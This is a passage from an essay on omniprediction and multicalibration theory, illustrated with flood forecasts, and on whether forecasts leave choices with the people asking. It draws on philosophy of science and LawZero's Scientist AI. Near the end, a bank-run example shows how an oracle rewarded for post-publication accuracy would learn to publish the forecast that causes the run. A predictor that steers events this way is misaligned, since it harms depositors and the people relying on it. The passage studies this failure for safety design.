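The main theorem of the 2021 paper is that a multicalibrated predictor is an omnipredictor for convex, Lipschitz losses. Both conditions apply to actions that come in degrees. Suppose the farmer can move any fraction t of the herd. The loss is t if the river stays low and t + 10(1 − t) = 10 − 9t if it floods. A loss is convex if, for either outcome, the loss from the average of two actions is never more than the average of their losses. It is Lipschitz with constant B if changing the action by any amount changes the loss by at most B times that amount. The farmer's loss is convex because both formulas are straight lines, and B is 9.

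The proof considers one cell, where every week has the same forecast p, and compares the best response to p with a rival rule c from the collection. The action under c can change from week to week because c uses the facts of the case.

First, we replace the rival's action in each flood week with its average action over all flood weeks, and do the same for the weeks without floods. No real rule could act this way, since nobody knows in advance which weeks will flood. But because the loss is convex, the replacement cannot increase the rival's average loss, so the comparison gets no easier for the predictor.

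The next step is to replace both averages with the rival's average action over the whole cell. Multicalibration ensures that the covariance between the rival's action and flooding is at most α in absolute value. This covariance equals the probability of a flood multiplied by the difference between the rival's average in flood weeks and its overall average. The corresponding product for dry weeks has the same absolute value, so it is also at most α. Because the loss is Lipschitz, the replacement changes the expected loss by at most αB for each outcome, or 2αB in total.

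The rival now takes the same action in every week of the cell. Since the river floods in a fraction p of those weeks, no single action does better on average than the best response to p. So the best response loses at most 2αB more than the original rival. Averaging over the cells gives the theorem.

For example, suppose that in the cell with forecast 0.4, a rival rule moves an average of 73 per cent of the herd in flood weeks and 68 per cent in other weeks, or 70 per cent overall. The covariance is 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.012, and the rival's expected loss is 1.78 a week. Moving 70 per cent every week would raise the loss by 0.12 to 1.90, and this increase is within the limit of 2 × 0.012 × 9 = 0.216. The best response to 0.4 is to move the whole herd, with a loss of 1.

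Under the theorem, the developer has to set α to ε/(2B) to bring every asker with constant B to within ε of the best rule. The procedure may then need up to B²/ε² corrections. For the farmer, guaranteeing a result within 0.1 a week of the best rule may take up to 8,100 corrections. Larger stakes require a smaller α, so the developer still has to know roughly how large the askers' losses can be. The theorem can also fail without convexity.

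A predictor that is multicalibrated for a collection of functions is also multicalibrated for weighted sums of them, with a tolerance that grows in proportion to the total weight. The developer therefore doesn't have to list every combination of rainfall and river level as a separate rule. The guarantee can hold within a group as well as on average. If the collection includes every rule restricted to each group, the predictor's best responses compete with the best rule for that group. The tolerance is worse for small groups, because the paper's bound divides by the group's share of all cases. Weeks with dam repairs make up 5 per cent of the total, so for rules with outputs between 0 and 1, the guarantee for those weeks is up to 40 times weaker.

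### A shorter proof by simulation

The proof above is rigorous, but it isn't obvious from it why calibration within groups should have anything to do with losses. Gopalan, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability*, found a more direct argument. They compare the real world with a simulation in which the forecasts are true by construction: whenever the oracle reports p, a biased coin with probability p decides whether the river floods. Their argument is a chain:

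real loss of the best response ≈ its simulated loss ≤ simulated loss of the rival rule ≈ real loss of the rival rule.

The middle inequality holds without any conditions. In the simulation, the forecasts are the true probabilities, so no rule can beat the best response to them.

The two approximations each need a condition, and a little algebra shows which. Let Δ(a) = ℓ(a, 1) − ℓ(a, 0) be the extra loss that an action suffers if the river floods. For the farmer, Δ is 10 for leaving the animals and 0 for moving them. Since y is either 0 or 1, the loss from an action is ℓ(a, 0) + yΔ(a). In the simulation y has average p, so the real loss exceeds the simulated loss by the average of

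Δ(a)(y − p).

Someone who follows the forecast chooses an action based only on p, so Δ(a) is the same in every week with the same forecast. If the oracle is calibrated, y − p averages zero over those weeks, so the real and simulated losses agree on average. This is the "no surprises" guarantee from the previous section.

The rival rule's action depends on the facts of the case. For this rule, the average is near zero if the forecast errors are uncorrelated with Δ applied to the rule's actions, a condition called multiaccuracy. For the rule "move when it rains upstream", Δ is 10 in dry weeks and 0 in rainy weeks, so the forecasts have to be right on average in dry weeks.

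The constant forecast of 0.2 shows how the argument fails without this condition. The forecast is calibrated, so the farmer who follows it loses 200 over 200 weeks, both in reality and in the simulation. The rule loses only 100 in reality, because dry weeks never flood. In the simulation, a fifth of the dry weeks flood while the animals are on low ground, which adds 200 and brings the rule's loss to 300. The farmer's best response to the forecast therefore does better than the rule in the simulation but worse in reality. After the forecast is corrected to 0.4 and 0, the farmer and the rule each lose 100 in both settings.

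If each approximation is accurate to within ε, the oracle is an omnipredictor with an error of at most 2ε. The two conditions together also imply loss outcome indistinguishability, the stronger property that Casacuberta and colleagues study.

Calibration plus multiaccuracy (or "calibrated multiaccuracy") is less demanding than multicalibration because the forecasts must be calibrated over all cases and right on average in each group, but need not be calibrated within each group. Gopalan and colleagues show that this is enough for every loss, convex or not, if the rival rules give only yes/no answers. Such a rule produces only two values of Δ, so it is enough for the forecasts to be right on average over all cases and in the group where the rule says yes. Calibrated multiaccuracy is also enough for the losses behind linear and logistic regression, two standard statistical methods. Rules with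 graded actions may require more. For Lipschitz losses, the forecasts should be right on average in each narrow band of the rule's output, such as the weeks when it would move between 40 and 45 per cent of the herd.

The weaker condition has a cost for people whose decisions all fall within one group. Suppose that an oracle covers 100 winter weeks and 100 summer weeks, with these results:

| Forecast | Winter weeks | Winter floods | Summer weeks | Summer floods |
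|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 20 |
| 0.4 | 50 | 30 | 50 | 10 |

The forecasts are calibrated overall, with 20 floods in the 100 weeks marked 0.2 and 40 in the 100 weeks marked 0.4. They are also right on average in each season, with 30 floods in 100 weeks and an average forecast of 0.3. But in summer, floods are less frequent in the weeks marked 0.4 than in those marked 0.2. A campsite owner who opens only in summer, and closes when the forecast is 0.4, loses 175 from closing and 200 from floods, a total of 375. The owner would lose only 300 by ignoring the oracle and never closing. Multicalibration rules out this pattern, so it is the better standard when askers belong to different groups.

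Multicalibration does not imply the simulation property for all convex losses, even though it implies omniprediction. It guarantees that the farmer does about as well as the best rule, but the forecasts may still give a wrong estimate of what that rule would have lost. A predictor with the simulation property also gets this estimate approximately right, but finding one requires searching over functions that depend on both the losses and the rules, which can be much harder than searching over the rules alone.

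When calibrated multiaccuracy is enough, achieving it takes little computation. The 2023 paper's algorithm alternates between correcting the forecasts for groups and recalibrating them. Both steps lower the squared error, so the algorithm needs only a few more searches than multiaccuracy alone and, in the worst case, far fewer than multicalibration.

### The cost in data and computation

The 2023 method needs a number of past cases that grows as 1/ε¹⁰, where ε is the permitted error. Halving the error would take about a thousand times as much data. Training for a single known loss needs only about 1/ε² cases, so at this point omniprediction seemed to require far more data.

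Okoroafor, Kleinberg and Kim (2025) removed most of that gap in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction*. Their method needs about d/ε² cases, where d measures how complicated the rules and losses are. Halving the error now takes four times as much data, as it does for a single loss. They did this by replacing full calibration with a weaker condition called proper calibration. It requires that, for every threshold, the forecasts above it and the forecasts below it each be right on average. This is enough to make real and simulated losses agree for anyone who takes the best response, because the loss of anyone who does so breaks down into simple losses with a single threshold each.

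However, an asker may still gain by reinterpreting forecasts that satisfy proper calibration. An oracle built this way can match the best rule in the comparison class and still be less trustworthy than a calibrated one.

The paper also covers an oracle that has to forecast week by week while the outcomes follow no fixed pattern. Regret is the total amount by which an asker does worse than the best rule in hindsight. After T forecasts, with N rules to compete against, the regret is about √(T log N), which matches the best possible rate for a single loss apart from a small logarithmic factor. With 10,000 forecasts and 1,000 rules, and ignoring constants, the regret is roughly 260 in total, or 0.026 per forecast.

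These results have two practical drawbacks. The method that uses data most efficiently takes too much computation, because its running time grows with the number of rules. A faster version relies on a routine that finds the best-fitting rule for a data set, and it may need about 1/ε⁴ cases. In both versions, the oracle also answers each question with a predictor picked at random from a collection, so two farmers with identical fields could get different answers to the same question.

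In *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, Noarov and Roth (2026) point out that this randomness also makes auditing harder and results more difficult to reproduce. Fixing the random choices in advance can destroy calibration. Suppose that two weather patterns are equally common, and that one always brings a flood and the other never does. In the safe pattern, the oracle reports 1/3 two thirds of the time and 2/3 otherwise. In the dangerous pattern, it reverses these proportions. The random forecasts are calibrated because floods occur in a third of the weeks marked 1/3 and in two thirds of the weeks marked 2/3. But if the developer assigns each pattern a fixed forecast of either 1/3 or 2/3, the expected calibration error is at least 1/6.

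The difficulty arises only for common situations, because the effects of fixing the random choices in many rare ones average out. Common situations provide data about their own frequencies, so Noarov and Roth compute a range of plausible probabilities for each situation, narrow for common ones and wide for rare ones. They train a random predictor that must stay near those ranges, then fix its random choices. The resulting deterministic omnipredictor needs no more data than a random one, apart from logarithmic factors.

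The table compares how the amounts of data grow. The last column ignores constants and logarithms, so it is useful for comparing methods but not for deciding how much data to collect.

| Goal and method | Cases needed | At ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Omniprediction, Gopalan and colleagues in 2023 | 1/ε¹⁰ | 10 billion |
| Omniprediction with random forecasts, *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* | d/ε² | 100d |
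| Omniprediction with fixed forecasts, Noarov and Roth | d/ε² | 100d |
| Multicalibration with fixed forecasts, best earlier method | 1/ε⁶ | 1 million |
| Multicalibration with fixed forecasts, Noarov and Roth | 1/ε³ | 1,000 |

When the number of groups is neither very small nor very large, no method can achieve multicalibration with fewer than 1/ε³ samples, ignoring logarithmic factors. A developer who wants the extra protection that multicalibration gives askers within each group therefore needs more data than omniprediction requires.

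### How many losses are too many

In *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond*, Liu, Luo and Ratliff (2026) proved that an oracle that forecasts week by week can't serve every possible asker. Even with only two simple rules in the comparison class, and losses between 0 and 1, any forecaster can face a sequence of outcomes for which some asker's regret is at least T/12 after T forecasts. The average regret per forecast is then at least 1/12, however long the oracle runs.

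In the proof, coin flips decide the outcomes, and the asker's threshold is chosen only afterwards. The facts of each case narrow in on a point so that, once all the flips are known, some threshold perfectly separates heads from tails for anyone who followed one of the rules. The other rule always gives a number 1/4 higher, and an asker who needs it has a threshold 1/4 higher too. If the oracle copies the lower rule, almost all of its forecasts fall below this asker's threshold, and the asker is wrong about half the time.

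This limits an earlier claim in *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* of about √T regret for a very broad class of losses, including all bounded proper ones. Liu and colleagues list that rate as valid only when the rival rules produce a finite set of values. Simple yes/no rules about rain or river levels meet this requirement, so the impossibility doesn't apply to the farmer or the organiser if the comparison class contains only such rules. It also doesn't apply when the developer trains on past cases that are representative of future ones.

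Regret can grow more slowly for losses that are mixable. Roughly, a loss is mixable if, for any several competing forecasts, there is a single forecast that does at least as well as a certain kind of average of them, whatever happens. Squared error is mixable, and so is any proper loss that changes smoothly with the forecast. The loss from the farmer's choice between moving the whole herd and leaving it is not mixable, because it jumps at the threshold. Liu and colleagues achieve a regret of about T^(1/3) for all mixable proper losses at once, and show that no forecaster can improve on this rate except by logarithmic factors. After a million forecasts, T^(1/3) is 100, while √T is 1,000. If the developer lists a finite number of mixable losses in advance, the regret need not grow with T.

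One of their algorithms achieves all of these rates with the same forecasts. Its regret is constant for squared error, about T^(1/3) for other mixable proper losses, and about √T for a finite list of bounded losses, which could include the farmer's and the organiser's.

### Checking and repairing an existing system

A developer who already has a forecasting system can start the learning procedure from that system's forecasts instead of from a constant. Gopalan and colleagues note in the 2021 paper that making a predictor multicalibrated in this way cannot increase its squared error. They cite a model of COVID-19 mortality risk as a real application of multicalibration. The procedure could also start from the probabilities that a language model states in its answers.

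The theorems don't show that those probabilities are calibrated, so that has to be measured. No finite record is enough to estimate calibration decision loss in general, but Gopalan and colleagues explain in their 2025 paper on efficient calibration that an auditor can efficiently estimate whether forecasts are right on average within every interval, such as 0.2 to 0.4. This is what "no surprises" requires, so an auditor can at least test that guarantee.

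The paper also gives guarantees for two common repair methods. Pool Adjacent Violators merges neighbouring forecasts whose observed frequencies are in the wrong order. In the umbrella example, it would change forecasts of 49.99 and 50.01 per cent to 50 per cent. Uniform-mass binning sorts the forecasts into bins with equal numbers of cases and replaces each forecast with the observed frequency in its bin. With enough data, either method produces a single set of forecasts that does nearly as well, for every proper loss, as the best reinterpretation from a family of order-preserving ones. Neither method uses the facts of the case, so neither would separate rainy weeks from dry ones if the original forecast was always 0.2.

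Checking within groups takes much more data. To measure a frequency near 0.3 to within 0.05, with 95 per cent confidence, an auditor needs about 320 questions whose answers are known. Doing this for ten forecast levels in each of 20 separate groups would take about 64,000 questions. To test for omniprediction, the auditor also has to name the losses and the rival rules, then compare what askers lose by following the forecasts with what they would lose by following the best of those rules.

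The auditor also has to decide which questions to include. Every guarantee based on past cases assumes that future ones come from the same population. That is reasonable for weekly forecasts of one river, at least until a new dam changes its flow. But a general oracle may be asked about rivers, elections and drug trials, and a good record on one kind of question is weak evidence of how it will do on the others.

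## The argument that forecasts leave the choice with the asker

A well-made predictor gives many people forecasts they can rely on. Its appeal as an oracle design also depends on the claim that people who receive forecasts instead of instructions still make their own choices. The argument for this claim has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A choice combines beliefs about what will happen with a valuation of the possible outcomes.
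2. A suitable forecast supplies all the beliefs that the choice needs.
3. A predictor can produce that forecast without using the valuation.
4. So the valuation, and with it the choice, can stay with the asker.

### Beliefs and valuations

The first premise is standard decision theory. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, illustrates it with someone deciding whether to skate on a frozen lake. They think the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break, and they would dislike a soaking as much as they would enjoy an afternoon's skating, so they should skate. A friend who agrees on the odds but hates cold water may be right not to.

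Jeffrey adds that a choice between two actions requires very little information about values. Our farmer needs only two numbers: moving the animals leaves the farmer 9 better off if the river floods and 1 worse off if it doesn't. The farmer can supply these without knowing anything about the river, and a hydrologist can supply p without knowing anything about the farm.

Some people decide in other ways. The statistician Abraham Wald proposed the minimax rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A farmer who followed it would move the animals every week, and the organiser would always cancel, whatever the forecast. Jeffrey thought this too pessimistic as a general policy because it treats nature as an opponent who wants to hurt us, but he conceded that extreme caution is sometimes wise. An oracle that reports probabilities instead of recommending actions also leaves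 the choice of rule to the asker, so it doesn't have to pick one for everybody.

The second premise depends on the word "suitable". The farmer needs only the probability of a flood because the flood is the only outcome that matters in the example, and because moving animals doesn't affect the river. A town that can open a sluice needs two probabilities of a flood, one if it opens the sluice and one if it doesn't. Somebody also has to choose which outcomes the oracle forecasts, which a later section discusses.

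### What the asker is supposed to gain

Betz's *In defence of the value free ideal* (2013) gives two reasons for keeping experts' moral and political values out of their findings. In a democracy, legitimate institutions should set collective goals, not a handful of experts. And people who rely on expert findings in private life would lose some of their autonomy if those findings depended on someone else's moral assumptions. Betz is writing about scientists, but both are also reasons for an oracle to leave the valuation to the asker, especially if one company's system answers questions for a whole country.

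Loss-agnostic prediction also lets developers avoid most of the difficulty of building human values into a system. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a paper from LawZero, describes those values as "notoriously difficult to specify", open to revision and far from universally shared. If the farmer buys insurance that reduces the loss from an unexpected flood from 10 to 4, the threshold for moving rises from 0.1 to 0.25, and the farmer can use the new threshold the same day. A system trained on the old loss would keep answering "move" at a flood probability of 0.15 until somebody retrained it.

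One model can also serve many users without learning their losses, but this gives them only limited privacy because their questions can reveal their interests. Someone who asks every Friday about flooding in one meadow, for example, reveals an interest in that meadow. A bulletin sent to everyone gives more privacy than an oracle that answers individual questions.

### Rudner's argument and Jeffrey's reply

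Philosophers of science were debating the third premise long before anyone defined an omnipredictor. *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) argues that because evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want much more confidence before accepting that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner concluded that scientists therefore make value judgements as part of their scientific work.

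This is clearly true of an oracle that answers "the river will flood" or "the river will not flood", because any such answer depends on a cutoff.

Jeffrey drew the opposite conclusion from the same point. He argued that if scientists can't accept hypotheses without making value judgements, then accepting hypotheses is not their job. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A physician wants to know whether to inoculate a child, and a veterinarian has the same question about a pet monkey. If the laboratory declares the vaccine safe by the veterinarian's standard, the physician may give a child vaccine that is too risky. The physician's stricter standard may lead the veterinarian to throw away vaccine that was good enough for a monkey, and even the strictest standard would be wrong for everyone with less at stake.

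Jeffrey thought the scientist could either make a separate decision for each case, or give the physician and the veterinarian the same probability and let each decide. The second option is loss-agnostic prediction, with a scientist in place of the oracle. Suppose the chance of live virus is 1 in 1,000, and the veterinarian will tolerate 1 in 100 but the physician only 1 in 100,000. The veterinarian goes ahead and the physician doesn't, without either having to persuade the laboratory to accept their threshold.

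He admitted that his view had great difficulties. It required a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities, and such a theory would be hard to apply in practice. It also looked nothing like ordinary science, since textbooks present Maxwell's equations without giving their probability. The need for such a theory is still a problem for an oracle, but the difference from ordinary science hardly matters, because an oracle can attach a probability to every answer.

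Rudner had anticipated the proposal three years earlier. He argued that determining that a probability is 0.3 means accepting the hypothesis that it is 0.3. If accepting hypotheses requires value judgements, then so does reporting probabilities. Jeffrey replied that it is not a scientist's job to accept hypotheses, including hypotheses about probabilities. But he considered Rudner's argument one of the strongest objections to his view, and conceded that the difficulties together might be fatal to it.

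I think the arithmetic of expected loss gives Jeffrey a better reply than the one he made.

Suppose a hydrologist thinks the chance of a flood is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.4, depending on whether the ground upstream is saturated. The expected loss of any action is linear in the chance of a flood, so its average over the two possibilities equals the expected loss at 0.3. Every asker who minimises expected loss should therefore act as if the chance were known to be 0.3. The hydrologist can report 0.3 even while being sure that the real chance is either 0.2 or 0.4.

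The reply works less well when the asker could find out more before deciding. At a forecast of 0.3, the campsite owner stays open, because the expected loss is 3 and closing would lose 3.5. Suppose the owner could check the ground first, and the check was equally likely to put the chance at 0.2 or 0.4. The owner would stay open at 0.2, with an expected loss of 2, and close at 0.4, losing 3.5. The average loss would be 2.75, so the check is worth up to 0.25, but an owner who hears only "0.3" can't know that.

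### Judgements that come before the number

The philosopher Carl Hempel used the term "inductive risk" for the risk of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. In *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, Douglas (2000) argued that scientists run the same kind of risk well before they state any conclusion, when they choose methods, classify data and interpret results.

Her main example is a study of dioxins in rats, which toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978 and regulators relied on heavily. Pathologists examined the same slides of rat liver for the original study, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and for the paper industry in 1990, and counted a different number of tumours each time. The seven pathologists in 1990 could not agree on how to classify the slides, so they voted, and treated four votes out of seven as a consensus. Maine relaxed its regulation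 after their reading.

Treating every borderline growth in the rats' livers as harmless makes dioxins look safer than they may be and puts the public at risk, while treating every one as cancerous may impose needless costs on industry. Concealing each rat's dose from the pathologists would have helped, but they could recognize the higher doses by the visible liver damage. Douglas concluded that the pathologists had to weigh the consequences of both errors.

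Developers rely on similar classifications when they train a predictor. Suppose that in 100 weeks with similar weather, the river clearly flooded in 30, stayed within its banks in 60, and covered only a footpath in the other 10. The predictor learns to report 0.3 if the record-keeper counts those 10 weeks as dry, and 0.4 if they count as floods. The campsite owner, whose threshold is 0.35, stays open in the first case and closes in the second. Both predictors are perfectly calibrated against their own records, and the guarantees for calibration and omniprediction give no reason to prefer either.

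Some of Douglas's other examples concern the choice of a model. A study with 50 rats in each group cannot detect a dose that gives cancer to an extra 1 per cent of them. Scientists who find no effect at low doses may conclude either that a safe threshold exists or that the risk shrinks with the dose but never disappears, and the data alone won't settle which is right. Similarly, past records alone won't settle which model an oracle should use to forecast a flood larger than any on record.

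Jeffrey would leave whoever uses the science to weigh the consequences of error. Douglas answered that people treat scientists' statements as authoritative, and that users can't weigh a risk they never hear of. The campsite owner is in that position, because they don't know that the footpath weeks exist.

### Saying less

In this example the developer can easily fix the problem by forecasting the two outcomes separately, with a 0.3 chance that the river floods the site and a 0.1 chance that it reaches only the footpath. Betz recommends this kind of approach in general. He accepts that scientists would have to make value judgements if policymakers needed plain answers from them, such as "dioxins cause cancer". But scientists can instead give ranges, report results under several models, or make the conclusion conditional on an assumption.

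In a 2009 book that Betz quotes, Douglas had already objected that a statement of uncertainty may itself be wrong, and that deciding it is accurate enough is a moral judgement. This repeats Rudner's second argument. Betz replied that scientists can weaken a claim until it is as secure as the claim that Africa is larger than Australia, at which point nobody needs to weigh the consequences of being wrong.

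Betz's model is the guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) gives its authors, which distinguishes six levels of understanding. At the highest level, authors may give a full probability distribution. At lower levels they may give only a range, an order of magnitude or the direction of a change, and at the lowest they may just report that scientists understand the process poorly. Stephen John replies in *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* that the panel still has to "translate" claims, and that the critics' argument applies to its work even on a refined version of Betz's view.

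Betz's proposal also creates a problem for the argument about choice. Suppose that the oracle replaces 0.3 with "between 0.2 and 0.5". The farmer should still move the animals and the organiser should still go ahead, because the whole range is on one side of each threshold. But the campsite owner loses 3.5 by closing and between 2 and 5 by staying open, so the owner has to decide how cautious to be without a single probability to use. Vaguer answers make the third premise safer, because the forecast depends less on the developer's judgement, but they weaken the second, because the forecast no longer supplies all the beliefs that the choice needs.

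Steele (2012), in *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's argument was flawed, but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers. The paper generalises Rudner's assumption about the form in which scientists must communicate results, and repairs his second argument by appealing to the difference between private and public decisions. The form of an answer matters for oracles too. If an oracle has to answer "low", "moderate" or "high", and "moderate" covers everything from 0.2 to 0.5, the campsite owner has the same trouble as with the range, even if the underlying system computed a precise 0.3. Whoever set the boundaries between the words decided which askers would find the answers useful.

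### What a bound on error settles

The theorems on calibration and omniprediction support a different answer to Rudner, who assumed that the expert has to settle on one standard of evidence. If an error bound holds for a whole class of losses, the expert can publish the size of the error and let each asker judge whether it is tolerable. This argument is an inference from the mathematics, and nobody quoted here makes it.

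Suppose an oracle's expected calibration error is 0.02. Hu and Wu's theorem implies that an asker whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1 loses at most 0.04 per decision by taking the forecasts at face value. The farmer's losses run from 0 to 10, so the limit is 0.4 a week. For a city with up to $100 million at stake, the limit is $4 million per decision. The farmer may be satisfied with that while the city pays for better forecasts, and the developer doesn't need to know which of them is asking.

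This considerably weakens Rudner's second argument, since an oracle can report 0.3 without anyone deciding that 0.3 is accurate enough for every purpose. But the developer still has to decide when the system is good enough to release. That decision raises Rudner's question again, though the developer faces it once and openly, instead of every time the oracle answers. With the most efficient known methods, cutting an omnipredictor's shortfall to a tenth takes about 100 times as many past cases, and whether that is worthwhile depends on what users stand to lose.

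The bound is also an empirical claim, and it could be wrong. An auditor needs about 560 questions to measure a frequency with 99 per cent confidence, compared with 320 for 95 per cent. Rudner pointed out that statisticians use such levels by custom, and that choosing one means choosing how often to be wrong. The auditor could follow Betz and publish the results at both levels. No such bound covers the footpath problem, because the auditor checks the forecasts against the records and takes the records as given.

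In *Inductive risk*, Dressel states a moderate form of the ideal of value-free science, in which scientists should avoid significant non-epistemic value judgements (moral or political ones, for example) as much as possible. Loss-agnostic prediction does fairly well by that standard. The third premise, as stated, is also narrower than the claim that Rudner attacked. It requires only that the predictor does not use *the asker's* valuation, so it holds even if the developer's values influenced the records, the model and the release date. But such influence weakens the assurance that only the asker's values affect the decision.

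### Earthquake forecasts after L'Aquila

Seismologists have tried to put this division of labour into practice. In March 2009, after months of small tremors near the Italian city of L'Aquila, a government advisory panel on major risks met there. Around the time of the meeting, a senior civil protection official told a television interviewer that the tremors were a favourable sign because they released energy, a claim that seismologists reject. Six days after the meeting, an earthquake killed more than 300 people. A court convicted six scientists and the official of manslaughter in 2012. Two years later, an appeal court acquitted the scientists and upheld the official's conviction but shortened the sentence.

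The Italian authorities had meanwhile set up the International Commission on Earthquake Forecasting. Its 2011 report recommended that scientists estimate the hazard and that civil protection authorities decide how to respond, using thresholds they set in advance. The commission noted that a cluster of tremors can raise the short-term probability of a large earthquake more than a hundredfold, but that it usually stays below 1 per cent a day.

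Separating the forecast from the decision is useful because the same probability can justify different actions for different people. Suppose the probability of an earthquake tonight is 0.5 per cent. If evacuating the city costs a twentieth of what it would save in an earthquake, evacuation is worthwhile only above a threshold of 5 per cent, so the city should stay put. A family in an old stone house may judge a night in the car to be a thousandth as bad as having the house fall on them. Their threshold is 0.1 per cent, so they should sleep outside. A single instruction to everyone, whether "stay calm" or "evacuate", would be wrong for either the family or the city.

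The recommendation has had mixed results. Italy's national geophysics institute built a system that regularly updates the probabilities, but for years it gave them to the civil protection department and not to the public. The separation therefore gave officials a choice that the family in the stone house did not get. Agencies in the United States and New Zealand do publish aftershock forecasts. Some seismologists have objected to the whole approach because they think preparedness should not change from week to week with such small probabilities.

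### Formal and effective choice

An asker has formal choice if they apply their own loss to the forecast and decide for themselves. They have effective choice if, in addition, nobody steers the decision through which questions the oracle answers, how it presents the answers, or what it leaves out. The four-step argument establishes formal choice. Effective choice is harder to secure because even a perfectly calibrated oracle can steer people.

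Suppose that whenever the animals have to move, the farmer rents high pasture from a landlord who also runs the oracle. The landlord gains by reporting the calibrated but uninformative 0.2 every week, because the farmer then rents the pasture for all 200 weeks instead of only the 100 with rain upstream. The farmer applies the right threshold every time and could find no lie in the records. Economists study cases like this as Bayesian persuasion.

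Omniprediction gives some protection here, because the constant forecast does worse than the rule "move when it rains upstream". But the landlord can still withhold any fact that no rule in the comparison class uses.

The guarantee does not cover how a forecast is presented. A 0.3 chance of a flood and a 0.7 chance of no flood lead to the same best response, but people may well react to them differently. A flood map that turns red at 0.3 has a built-in threshold that suits an asker with a cost-loss ratio of 0.3 but misleads the farmer in any week when the chance of a flood is between 0.1 and 0.3. L'Aquila's residents were free to choose where to sleep before the earthquake, but many had heard an official say that the tremors were good news.

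The guarantee also doesn't cover questions that the oracle refuses to answer. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest that a public version of their system might be safe if users could ask only for facts, not about the behaviour of agents, and a second copy of the system filtered out questions whose answers would probably cause harm. There are good reasons for such limits, but under a strict reading of the rule, a council that asked whether the town upstream will open its dam would get no answer, because the question is about the behaviour of agents. The council would still choose its own flood defences, but with less information than the developer could have given it.

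Follow-up questions are probably an asker's best defence. The landlord's scheme fails if the farmer can ask for the chance of a flood in a week without rain upstream and get an honest answer, and the campsite owner can ask whether checking the ground would change the forecast. This is an advantage of a question-answering system over a printed bulletin, but each further question reduces the promised privacy by revealing more to the operator about what the asker cares about. The defence also works only if the oracle answers the follow-up as disinterestedly as it answered the first question.

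## Whether a predictor indifferent to its users' losses is also free of goals

An oracle can ignore every asker's losses and still favour some outcomes over others. The river example does not show this problem because publishing a flood forecast has no effect on the river, but forecasts about people can change the events they describe.

### Two accurate forecasts of one bank run

Suppose depositors watch an oracle's published probability of a run on their bank. If the figure is below 0.5, they stay calm and the probability of a run is 0.05. If it is 0.5 or higher, they rush to withdraw their money and the probability is 0.95. Both 0.05 and 0.95 are self-fulfilling forecasts, which become accurate because people react to them.

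The oracle's expected squared error is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 whether it publishes 0.05 or 0.95, so accuracy gives no reason to prefer either forecast. But the choice largely determines whether the bank fails. Across 100 such banks, publishing 0.05 leads to about 5 runs and publishing 0.95 leads to about 95. The forecasts are calibrated either way, and the oracle has been given no information about what any depositor stands to lose.

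A depositor can safely act on either forecast. Suppose that withdrawing early costs 1 and getting caught in a run costs 10, so the depositor should withdraw if the probability of a run is above 0.1. If the forecast is 0.05, the best response is to leave the money in, with an expected loss of 0.5. If it is 0.95, the best response is to withdraw, with a loss of 1. Both choices are right, but the expected loss is twice as large under the second forecast. This difference doesn't affect whether the oracle meets the omniprediction standard, which compares actions while taking the outcomes as given.

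A small change in the numbers would also break the tie between the two answers. If a high figure raised the probability of a run to 0.99 instead of 0.95, publishing 0.99 would have an expected squared error of 0.0099, much better than 0.0475. Training that rewarded the oracle for its score after publication would then teach it to publish the figure that ruins the bank, because that outcome would be easier to predict.

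A different scoring rule can have the same effect. One proper rule gives the forecaster a penalty of p if there is no run and p − 1 − ln p if there is one. In the original example, the expected penalty is about 0.150 for publishing 0.05 and about 0.049 for publishing 0.95, so this rule favours the run, even if the developer who chose it had no preference about whether one happened.

### Four properties that come apart

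The bank oracle shows why four easily confused properties should be kept separate. Two of them, being loss-agnostic and being calibrated, came up in the river example. The other two concern the oracle's influence on events. Its training is consequence-invariant if no training signal depends on what its answers cause in the world, and the oracle is non-agentic if it doesn't choose its answers to bring about preferred states of the world. The table compares four systems on the first three properties.

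| System | Loss-agnostic | Calibrated | Consequence-invariant training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood forecaster fitted to old records by Brier score | Yes | Roughly | Yes |
| "Move" alarm fitted to old records by the farmer's loss | No | Gives no probabilities | Yes |
| Oracle that answers 0.5 to every question | Yes | No | Yes |
| Bank oracle rewarded for its Brier score after publication | Yes | Yes | No |

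The last system is both loss-agnostic and calibrated, but it is the only one whose training rewards it for steering events. So an oracle can have both properties and still be agentic.

Keeping askers' losses out of training does remove one way a predictor could acquire goals. If the developer rewarded the bank oracle whenever depositors lost little, training would push it towards publishing 0.05, because depositors then lose 0.5 on average instead of 1. Most people would welcome that result, but the oracle would be choosing its answers for their effects.

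Fornasiere and colleagues set an even stricter standard. In their view, a classifier trained on ordinary log likelihood has no goal, but one trained with artificial double weight on one class has a preference. If a developer counted every flood twice because farmers fear floods, a forecaster that should report a 0.3 probability of flooding would report 0.46. Going by the two definitions, loss-agnostic training overlaps on this point with LawZero's idea of a system without preferences, because it rules out such weights.

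Consequence-invariant training isn't quite enough to keep a predictor free of goals. The predictor could still acquire them by accident, for instance by learning to imitate people who have them. LawZero's design also tries to prevent this.

### The Scientist AI

The Scientist AI is the most complete design for a non-agentic oracle. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed it in 2025, and LawZero published an overview in March 2026. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) added a formal safety argument that July.

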